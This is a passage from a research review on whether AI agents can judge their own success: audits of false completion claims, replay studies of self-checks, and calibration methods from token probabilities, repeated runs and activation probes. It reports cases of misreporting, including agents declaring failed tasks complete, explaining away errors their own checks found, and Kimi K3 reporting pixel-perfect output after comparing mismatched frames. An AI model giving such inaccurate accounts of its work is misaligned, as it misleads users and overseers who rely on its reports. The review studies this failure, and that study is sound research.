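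The researchers chose only failed runs, which excludes runs in which an agent used such evidence to recover and complete the task, so their figures can't show how often agents ignore warnings in general. A language model also did all the annotation. In 52 of 88 runs, it placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive, but the researchers report no comparison with human judgments for its labels of ignored evidence.

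In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 desktop tasks and searched its reasoning in both failed and successful runs for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles". Such phrases appeared in 83% of the 71 failed runs and 45% of the 290 successful ones. Failed runs contained about seven times as many of these phrases but were only 2.4 times as long, so length explains only part of the difference. The rate of these phrases predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76, though this figure reflects task difficulty as well as trouble during the run.

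A single remark expressing doubt is weak evidence that a run will fail. If a person had stepped in at every such remark, they would have interrupted 190 runs, of which 59 (31%) were going to fail, compared with 20% of all runs. The agent also did not reliably act on even its most explicit doubts. In one failed run, it wrote that it "should declare the task as infeasible" and then marked the task as done.

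## Audits and replays of finished runs

Researchers can also study judgment without asking agents for a probability, by comparing their completion claims with the grader's verdicts after the runs end. They can calculate the share of failures that ended in a claim of success, or the share of success claims that were false. Someone who receives a completion claim needs the second figure. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always claims success, it claims success on all 10 failures, but only 10% of its claims are false.

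The two figures can move in opposite directions. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that controlled simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as lining up dominoes and inserting a graphics card. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate program used the recorded positions of the objects to decide whether the task had succeeded, and the agent never saw the program's verdict.

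In one comparison, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, controlled the arm in three ways, for 90 episodes each: choosing one action at a time, sending fixed sequences of actions, or writing short programs that could observe the scene and react. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. The last column assumes that every successful episode ended in a claim of success.

| Control of the arm | Successes | Failures | Failures ending in a claim | Claims that were false |
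|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 52 | 38 | 27 (71%) | 34% |
| Fixed sequences | 59 | 31 | 24 (77%) | 29% |
| Programs | 68 | 22 | 19 (86%) | 22% |

The agent's claims that it had completed the task were more reliable when it used programs than when it acted step by step, but a larger share of its failures with programs ended in such a claim. One possible reason is that acting step by step took about twice as many turns, so more failures may have hit a limit before the agent could claim anything.

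### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Bai and colleagues' main comparison covers 390 episodes per agent, across 13 ways of controlling the arm. Claude Code failed 117 episodes and declared 96 of them (82.1%) complete. Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, failed 110 and declared 78 of them (70.9%) complete. Both agents declared every successful episode complete, so 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. Treated as yes-or-no estimates of success, the claims have an AUROC of 0.59 for Claude Code and 0.65 for Codex.

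Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, tested a system called ParaGUI on 233 desktop tasks, including web searches, online shopping and file editing. One model plans the work and assigns parts of it to up to five workers, each with its own desktop. ParaGUI failed 125 tasks and reported success on 111 of them. In the other 14, it either declared failure or ran out of steps.

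About a third of the failed tasks asked for information, and on those a wrong answer counts as a false claim of success. For these tasks, the figure partly measures how willing the agent is to answer, much as the hallucination rate does for factual questions.

An agent can end a run without claiming that it succeeded. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a research paper, its code and a nearly empty virtual machine, and told them to install everything needed to run the code. The models failed 181 of 255 runs. In 102 of these failures the agent ended the run itself, and in the rest it hit a limit or otherwise didn't finish. The researchers describe the 102 as a problem of completion judgment.

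But the agents also had to write a status report. In the 102 failures, 60 reports listed the status as success and 32 as partial. Wang and colleagues count both as mismatches with the grader. A partial status is fair warning, however, and only one of the 33 self-stopped runs with that status passed. If only reports of success are counted, 60 of the 181 failures, or 33%, were false completions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared combinations of models and harnesses. They read all 45 failures of one pairing, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Thirty-five of the failures ended with a final report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified every requirement.

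The table shows the four audits together. Except for the robot episodes, the last column again assumes that every successful run ended in a claim of success. If some did not, the actual share of false claims is higher.

| Study and agent | Failed runs | Failures ending in a claim | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 117 of 390 | 82% | 26% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 110 of 390 | 71% | 22% |
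| ParaGUI | 125 of 233 | 89% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 | 45 of 63 | 78% | 66% |
| DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 of 51 | 48% | 32% |
| DeployBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 of 51 | 19% | 17% |
| DeployBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 of 51 | 41% | 52% |
| DeployBench, Grok 4.20 | 45 of 51 | 24% | 65% |
| DeployBench, GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 of 51 | 36% | 81% |

GPT-5.4-Mini claimed success on a smaller share of its failures than GPT-5.3-Codex did. Its claims were still far less reliable, because it succeeded on only four tasks.

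An agent that claims success in few of its failed runs doesn't necessarily have good judgment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped by itself in only five of its 27 failures, so in the other 22 it may never have got as far as judging its work complete. The time limits in DeployBench ranged from 10 to 60 minutes, and longer ones might have produced more successes, more false claims or both. Differences between the studies are therefore weak evidence about which agents judge themselves best.

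### Failures the agent could have seen

Some of the robot agents' failures were visible in images they already had. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra only the task and the last camera images the agent received before declaring completion. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's. It also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's, so it was not catching false claims simply by rejecting most claims.

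These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. A judge with only the final images would do worse on the tasks they left out.

The judge and Codex used the same model, so Codex's false claims did not arise mainly because the model couldn't interpret the images. The judge's fresh conversation may have helped, as in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. The judge's task was also easier because it received one direct question and a few images, whereas the agent had to decide for itself, at the end of a long episode, whether to look again. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look at the scene, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way, although the harness had sent both agents new images after every reply that moved an arm.

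An agent can also describe a fault correctly and still declare the task complete. In one episode, Codex had to build a chain of dominoes that would topple toward a bell. It reported placing four upright dominoes and said that another "fell during handling", but still declared the task complete. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain.

In three of the 35 failures that ended with a final report, Kimi K3 also explained away a discrepancy that its own check had found. It blamed a fault in its test code in one run, existing behavior in the original software in another, and something it had already fixed in the third. The grader later failed the work on exactly the points that the agent had dismissed.

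Li and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they compared runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses. When an agent's own test could provide the decisive evidence, agents in failing runs tended to skip the test or dismiss its result. But only three of the 35 final reports came after the agent had seen a discrepancy, so in most of these failures the agent's checks probably revealed nothing wrong.

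### Checks of the wrong target

A check can pass because it tests something easier than the task. In DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 32 failed runs themselves, always after running a substantial check, such as a script or a training command from the project. GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok 4.20 ran a substantial check in 54 of the 70 failed runs they ended themselves. In the other 16, they only imported a library, printed a help page, ran a toy example or wrote the report.

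One of the tasks was to set up the code for AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models to new tasks with little compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden grader then ran the paper's real training script for three steps on 64 examples. The script crashed at once because it was missing a package that the toy model had not needed.

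The instructions partly explain such weak checks. Wang and colleagues told the agents to run a simple test, such as a small demo, rather than the paper's full experiments, and a toy example fits that description. But they also told the agents that experiments would follow in the same folder, so an agent whose environment couldn't start the paper's script had still failed the task.

Kimi K3 changed its own standard during the work. The task was to design a chip for a simple game console whose video output had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the reference image, so it built a software model of the console to compare against. After repairs had removed most of the differences, it compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of the software model's. The two frames matched, and the agent reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 of the 61,440 pixels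 wrong. In another harness, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed.

Reminding the agent to check again did not help, because it repeated the same comparison. The openJiuwen harness prompts agents to re-check every stated requirement before they finish, and Kimi K3 received this prompt in 54 of its 63 runs. On the console task, it spent seven more turns checking and reached the same conclusion. The prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues examined. The prompt may partly explain why all 35 final reports stated that every requirement had been verified, since it called for that check just before the reports were written.

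Checking each action can also fail to show whether the agent completed the task. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks to the robot tasks that reported whether each grasp or placement had worked. The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels. In one version the agent only received the results, and in another the system also retried failed actions. Each version ran for 60 episodes.

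| Version | Successes | Failures | Failures ending in a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Results reported | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Results reported and failed actions retried | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage falls from row to row, but the number of false claims barely changes and is highest with retries. The percentage falls in the last row only because there were more failures. Only two of 32 retries recovered from a failed grasp. With so few episodes, the small differences could easily be due to chance, but the checks clearly didn't solve the problem. An arm can still build the wrong thing even if it grasps and places every piece correctly.

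ParaGUI had a similar weakness on some shopping tasks. The planner assigned a worker to each store to bookmark its cheapest offer, but never compared the offers across stores, so the overall result would be wrong even if every worker did its part correctly. The planner also received only written summaries from its workers, with no screenshots. When a worker reported success on a spreadsheet it had damaged, the planner had no independent evidence of the damage.

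Yu and colleagues assigned each of the 111 false claims one main cause. They attributed 59 to a worker's mistake, such as misreading a value, 20 to a poor division of the task and 13 to errors in combining results. They described the remaining 19 as premature claims of success. Poor checking may have contributed to more than 19 failures, because the audit counts only one cause for each. If a worker misreads a value and never checks it again, for example, the audit counts the misreading but not the failure to check.

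*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 failed desktop runs by GPT-5.4 and identified gaps in self-checking as a recurring problem. But it classified each case under the navigation or workflow error that accompanied it, so its totals don't show how common these gaps were.

### Replaying the first complete solution

Audits of failed runs can't show how good an agent's checks are, because they leave out the checks that caught an error and led to a success. They also grade only the final result, and the agent may have changed its work several times since the check. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, solved both problems by grading the work as it stood just before the agent first checked it. They studied ten models on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs per task and the same simple harness for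 all models. The method has four steps:

1. Three language models read the record of each run without seeing its grade. They find the earliest action after which the agent had a complete solution that it could have submitted, even if that solution was wrong.
2. The same models note whether the agent then checked the solution. They classify the outcome of its first round of checks as an error, a pass or no usable result. This round ends when the agent begins a repair.
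3. The researchers start a fresh copy of the task environment and replay the agent's recorded commands up to the point identified in the first step. They then run the official grader on the restored state.
4. They compare the outcome of the agent's check with this grade, and with the grade of the work at the end of the run.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. It wrote a proof with no gaps, which counted as its first complete solution, and passed it to a proof-checking program, which reported an error on one line. The agent corrected that part, the program accepted the new version, and the final work passed the grader. When the first complete proof was restored and graded, the grader rejected it. The run therefore counts as a case where the agent detected and repaired an error.

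Of the 2,549 replays, 2,498 produced a valid grade. The labels from the three language models are less certain. All three models agreed on the exact point of the first complete solution in 74% of runs, and on whether and how the agent checked it in 85%. In most of the other runs, two models agreed and their label was used. For 20 runs with labels that people had corrected, the three models matched the corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time.

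Misidentifying the first complete solution would matter most if the chosen point were too early. The grader would then fail work that the agent hadn't finished, and a check that found nothing wrong with the finished parts would be counted as missing an error.

With these caveats, the averages across the ten models were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% |
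| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.65% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although the harness did not instruct them to. However, even a minimal check counted, such as listing a folder to see whether the required file existed. If the file was there, the solution passed the check. Merely saying that the work looked correct did not count.

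The figure of 61.43% measures how often checks produced evidence of an error, so it may also overstate how often agents recognized one. The labeling instructions count an error as exposed if it is visible in the output of a check, even if the agent at first overlooks it. Robot agents that declared success despite a fallen domino show that an agent can have evidence of an error and not recognize it.

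### What a passed check is worth

A check that passes 90% of correct solutions and catches 61% of wrong ones may sound fairly useful. But a passed solution is correct only about half the time, because most of the first solutions were wrong to begin with. Take 100 solutions, and use the averages across models:

- About 32 are correct. The check passes 90.25% of them, or 29.
- About 68 are wrong. The check exposes an error in 61.43% of them, or 42, and the other 26 pass.

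The agent therefore sees 55 passes, of which 29 are correct, or about 53%, so a pass is only weak evidence that the work is correct. The 53% is slightly above the reported 51.52% because it combines averages across ten models, whereas Luo and colleagues calculated the share for each model first. The check also raises about 45 alarms, and 42 of them are real, so an alarm is strong evidence of an error.

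In general, let *a* be the share of solutions that are correct before the check, *c* the share of correct solutions that pass, and *d* the share of wrong solutions that the check catches. If every check gives a usable result, then

P(correct | pass) = *ac* / [*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)].

A pass on the same check is much more reliable when the agent usually gets things right. If 80 of the 100 solutions were correct, 72 correct ones and about 8 wrong ones would pass, so 90% of the passing solutions would be correct. An agent could therefore learn on easy tasks that its checks are reliable and then trust them too much on hard ones.

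The differences between models follow the same logic. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | First solutions correct | Errors exposed | Passes correct | Exposed errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
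| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |

The stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of their errors. These models may make fewer mistakes that cause an obvious crash, so their remaining errors are harder to find. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found that outside monitors had more trouble predicting strong agents' failures.

A pass raises the odds that a solution is correct about threefold for Qwen3.5-9B, but less than twofold for GPT-5.5. The solutions that GPT-5.5 passes are still correct more than twice as often as those that Qwen3.5-9B passes, because about half of GPT-5.5's solutions were correct before it checked them. As with false completion claims, the reliability of a pass depends as much on how often the agent succeeds as on how well it judges.

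The 51.52% is from the first round of checks, and agents often kept working afterward, so the figure doesn't mean that half of their final completion claims were false. By the end of the runs, average accuracy had risen from 32% to 57%.

### From finding an error to fixing it

Agents ended with a correct solution in only about half the runs in which their first check had exposed a real error. They may have fixed more than half of the errors they found, because an agent that repairs one error but misses another still counts as having failed.

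Li and colleagues' results suggest that fixing a known fault is often the easier part. They examined 192 failure signals, such as error messages, in ten pairs of runs. Agents responded to 133 of them by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix, which resolved 116 (87%). This rate isn't directly comparable with the one in the replay study, which used different tasks and harnesses. Resolving an error message is also a lower standard than passing the grader.

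Repairs after a failed first check account for an estimated 18 or 19 points of the 25-point rise in accuracy, based on multiplying each model's share of wrong solutions by its detection and repair rates, then averaging over the models. Most of the rest probably comes from later work on solutions that had passed the first check, or from solutions that the labeling models had marked as complete too early.

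Across the ten models, those that repaired more errors tended to have higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery is important, and went on to train agents to check and repair their work. The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because a repair counts as successful only if the final solution is correct, so the two measures partly overlap. More capable models would also tend to do better on both measures, even if repairing errors had no special importance.

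## Confidence computed from outputs and repeated runs

Agents' completion claims are unreliable and the probabilities they state are usually too high, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate whether an agent succeeded. They can calculate an estimate from the probabilities of the text the agent wrote, run the task again and check whether the agent does the same thing, or ask a model to judge the finished transcript.

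### How the estimates are calculated

For an action made of *L* tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, a common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave them:

turn score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*).

A run has many turns, so the scores for each turn have to be combined into one. If four turns score 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, the mean is 0.86, the minimum 0.60, the first 0.95 and the last 0.99. The minimum suits tasks that one bad step can ruin, and the first score suits tasks where errors start early. None of these numbers is a probability of success, so they are useful only for ranking runs until someone recalibrates them.

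For tasks that end in a short answer, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Tian and colleagues used this measure for single questions.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses this score to decide which tasks to accept from an agent. With ten runs per task, the error rate among accepted tasks fell steadily as the required agreement rose.

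Many agent tasks have no short answer, so Bouchard and Chauhan compare what the agent did in each run. One of their measures takes the kinds of action in the original run, *S*, and in an extra run, *S*′, and calculates

overlap = |*S* ∩ *S*′| / |*S* ∪ *S*′|,

which is the number of kinds that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. If the agent searched, opened a file and edited it in one run, and did all that and sent a message in another, the overlap is 3/4. Another measure uses a separate language model that reads two transcripts and decides whether they reached the same outcome, without judging whether that outcome is correct. The estimate is the share of extra runs that match the original.

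Kadavath and colleagues developed P(True) for single answers, but it needs little change to work for agents. The model judges the agent's transcript, up to the final action, rather than an answer. If the probability of "true" isn't available, the model can output a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent succeeded, along with the probability that the verdict is right. A "no" with 80% confidence then becomes a 20% chance of success.

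### A comparison on the same runs

In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan tested all three approaches on 478 tasks, with 200 from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and 278 from the airline, retail and telecom parts of Tau2-Bench. The five models they used were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, none of which is among the strongest now available. Each model attempted every task once with randomness turned off, and they used the estimates to predict whether that attempt succeeded. They measured agreement using three more attempts with some randomness.

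The table gives the cost per task and the AUROC. The average covers the 20 combinations of model and dataset, using the best-performing measure of each type in each combination.

| Type of estimate | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Verdict on the transcript | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
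| Agreement of closing messages | 3 | 6, to a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of outcomes, as judged by a model | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that agreement is often the best type, that a verdict on the transcript is the best low-compute method in most settings, and that no method works in every setting. The averages overstate how well the types with more measures would work in practice, because a user would have to pick a measure before knowing which does best. There were a dozen token-probability measures, four for actions, two for verdicts and one for judged outcomes.

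On the 15 Tau2-Bench combinations, the best single token-probability rule averages 0.53, P(True) 0.59 and judged agreement of outcomes 0.68. Rating runs with fewer agent turns as more likely to have succeeded averages 0.66, about as good as judged agreement, and doesn't require three extra runs and a judge. The study doesn't test whether agreement adds anything once the length of the run is known.

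Token probabilities failed mainly because the best way to combine them across turns varied. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns but 0.23 when taken from only the first turn. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum over turns had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the agent's failures usually had higher token probabilities than its successes. Of the 240 AUROC results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, including 21 whose entire 95% interval was below 0.5.

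P(True)'s score depended heavily on the kind of task. It was between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, yet P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3, so their success rates don't explain the difference.

Most individual comparisons are too imprecise to rank the methods. The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, and about 0.17 where successes or failures were rare. On the airline tasks, the best measure of agreement beat the best verdict for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B, where agreement scored 0.87 and the verdict scored 0.43.

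Running a task three extra times also makes it about four times as expensive, and an agent can't repeat real actions, such as booking a flight, just to check its consistency. Each run needs its own copy of the environment. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* adds that runs aren't independent if an earlier one has changed a database that later ones use.

Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version that needs less compute on the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini. They kept the recorded conversation fixed and had the model choose its next action five more times at each of 647 points. The best AUROC was 0.59, based on only 12 successes and 38 failures. Much of the value of repeated runs may therefore come from seeing where different choices lead.

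### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement between runs measures how predictable an agent is. As the number of runs grows, the agreement score approaches the probability that the agent gives its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If two spreadsheets contain sales figures and the agent always opens the outdated one because it comes first in the folder, every run will produce the same wrong total, and adding runs will only make the agreement look more convincing.

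Bouchard and Chauhan checked how often this happened by sorting pairs of Tau2-Bench runs by their success labels.

| Outcome of the two runs | Pairs | Judged to have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 95% |
| One succeeded | 1,029 | 22% |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 40% |

Agreement between runs helps identify success because there are many ways to fail, so two failures agree much less often than two successes. But failures still agree 40% of the time, which is often enough to cause errors. Tasks that an agent solved in all four runs had an average agreement of 0.96, while tasks it solved sometimes and tasks it never solved both averaged 0.40. High agreement can therefore identify tasks the agent reliably solves, but low agreement doesn't distinguish a task it might solve from one it can't. Agreement has almost no benefit for an agent that reliably solves very few tasks.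 For example, GPT-4o mini completed 11% of the telecom tasks, and judged agreement there had an AUROC of 0.34.

Repeated runs can also agree on single answers that are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that the model was confidently wrong in every replication on 28% of distinct cases. Its preference for options in certain positions explained part of the agreement.

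*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta that taking the most common answer from several runs improves the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most two percentage points, because they commit to early errors that further sampling doesn't remove.

### Passing uncertainty from one step to the next

An average over turns treats every step alike. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course:

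*U*(run) = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*W*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)²],

where *N* is the number of steps, *U*ᵢ is the uncertainty of step *i*, calculated from its token probabilities, and *W*ᵢ is its weight. Squaring makes a few very uncertain steps count for more than they would in an ordinary average. To set the weights, SAUP measures how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each action fits the result it returned. A statistical model trained on hand-labeled steps uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

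On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.81 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.72 for the same formula with equal weights. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the weights made no difference (both 0.78). Bouchard and Chauhan tried similar weightings on Tau2-Bench, and the best averaged only 0.43. Their result isn't a direct test of SAUP because they had no hand-labeled steps and no separate record of the agent's reasoning, but it does show that this kind of weighting is hard to apply without them.

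Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from the fact that a step can look certain only because an earlier choice has already settled it. Suppose an agent picks one of two spreadsheets at random and then copies the total from it without hesitation. The copying step involves no uncertainty once the spreadsheet is chosen, but the total in the report is still a coin flip. In terms of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty written *H*,

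*H*(step) = *H*(step | earlier steps) + *I*(step; earlier steps).

The last term, called mutual information, is the uncertainty the step inherits. In the example, it is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and the other term is zero.

UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty because calculating it exactly would require following every possible sequence of choices. At each step, it samples ten options and follows one. The more the other options differ from the one it followed, the more uncertainty it treats the step as passing on. It repeats this for ten complete runs.

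On AgentBench's operating-system tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged the uncertainty of separate steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. The gains are small for a method that needs ten runs and ten samples at every step, although the simpler methods used the same samples.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

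Researchers can use runs with known outcomes to fit a rule for combining steps, instead of choosing the rule themselves. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which reduces each run to 48 numbers, nearly all calculated from token probabilities.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Average change in confidence, largest drop, difference between the first and last steps |
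| First and last steps | 14 | Average confidence and its variation within each of the two steps |
| Stability | 10 | Typical variation within a step, and how much this differs between steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, average number of tokens per step |

A logistic regression uses these features to estimate the probability of success. It extends Platt scaling from one input to 48, each with its own weight. The weights are fitted on at most 500 labeled runs per benchmark, with a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting. One version sets most weights to zero and keeps between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. With so little data, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the raw probabilities.

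The next table compares that version with two alternatives on three of the eight benchmarks, using an agent based on GPT-4.1. SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
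| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The largest improvement, on Humanity's Last Exam, is the least informative because a constant forecast of 10% would also have a Brier score of 0.09. The scores imply that only about one run in ten succeeded there. Temperature scaling probably did badly on that benchmark because it only moves estimates toward or away from 50%, so it can't bring a high estimate down to 10%. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and it rose by 0.02 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.05 on SimpleQA and 0.10 on GPQA.

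The most useful features differed between benchmarks, but the single most important one usually came from the first or last step. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, AUROC reached 0.84, compared with an average of about 0.72 within those benchmarks. Some of the pooled score must come from recognizing which benchmark a run belongs to, since the five structural features alone scored 0.78. Because each question was run only once, the scores within a benchmark may also partly reflect question difficulty.

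To test transfer, the researchers fitted the model on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. Figures in parentheses are for a model fitted on the target benchmark. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.183 (0.183) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.330 (0.213) | 0.629 (0.706) |
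| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 (0.055) | 0.131 (0.136) | 0.689 (0.665) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.349 (0.090) | 0.645 (0.644) |

Transfer worked well between some sets of questions and badly between others. A model fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on that benchmark, but it overestimated their success rate by about 50 percentage points. A small set of labeled runs from the new benchmark could correct that error. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA also made the ranking worse, which recalibration wouldn't fix.

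Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which was not among them. It had the lowest ECE of any method on GAIA, 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted on GAIA. The model fitted on GAIA had the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). Forecasting 50% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

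## Experiments that read internal representations

Holistic Trajectory Calibration and similar methods rely on an agent's text, its actions and the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing output. If activations contain information about success that the model's stated confidence leaves out, developers could use them to estimate an agent's chance of success without asking it.

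### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as eventual success, from these states. To build one, researchers take four steps:

1. They run the model on tasks with known outcomes and record the hidden state *h* at one layer and position, such as the end of the prompt. The model itself doesn't change.
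2. They fit a weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant *b*, so that P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))) is high for successes and low for failures. Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.
3. They repeat this at other layers and choose the best layer on a separate set of tasks.
4. They test the chosen probe on tasks it has not seen.

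Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, their weights were 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant was −0.3. The sum would be (0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives an estimated 69% chance of success. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the estimate rises as a state moves in that direction.

### Probes on coding agents

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two ways of predicting an agent's success from its activations. Three small coding models attempted 200 command-line tasks in Bash, 1,014 database questions in SQL and 971 short Python problems, with at most ten turns per task.

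Their action probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of each action, just before the environment carries the action out. It averages these states over the run, leaving out the final submission, and compresses the average to 64 numbers before fitting the weights. The other method measures how far the hidden state moves between points in the run, such as from the agent's reasoning to its action. One of its measures is

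displacement = 1 − cos(angle between the two states),

which is zero when both states point the same way. A logistic regression combines 28 features of this kind.

The table compares the AUROC of both methods with that of average token probability and Holistic Trajectory Calibration.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Token probability | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | State movement | Action probe |
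|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 34% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | SQL | 71% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| | Python | 51% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 30% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | SQL | 67% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | Python | 47% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 23% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
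| | SQL | 50% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| | Python | 36% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The action probe was best in eight of the nine settings and averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, had only about 45 successes, so the order of the methods there could easily be due to chance. State movement beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in only five settings.

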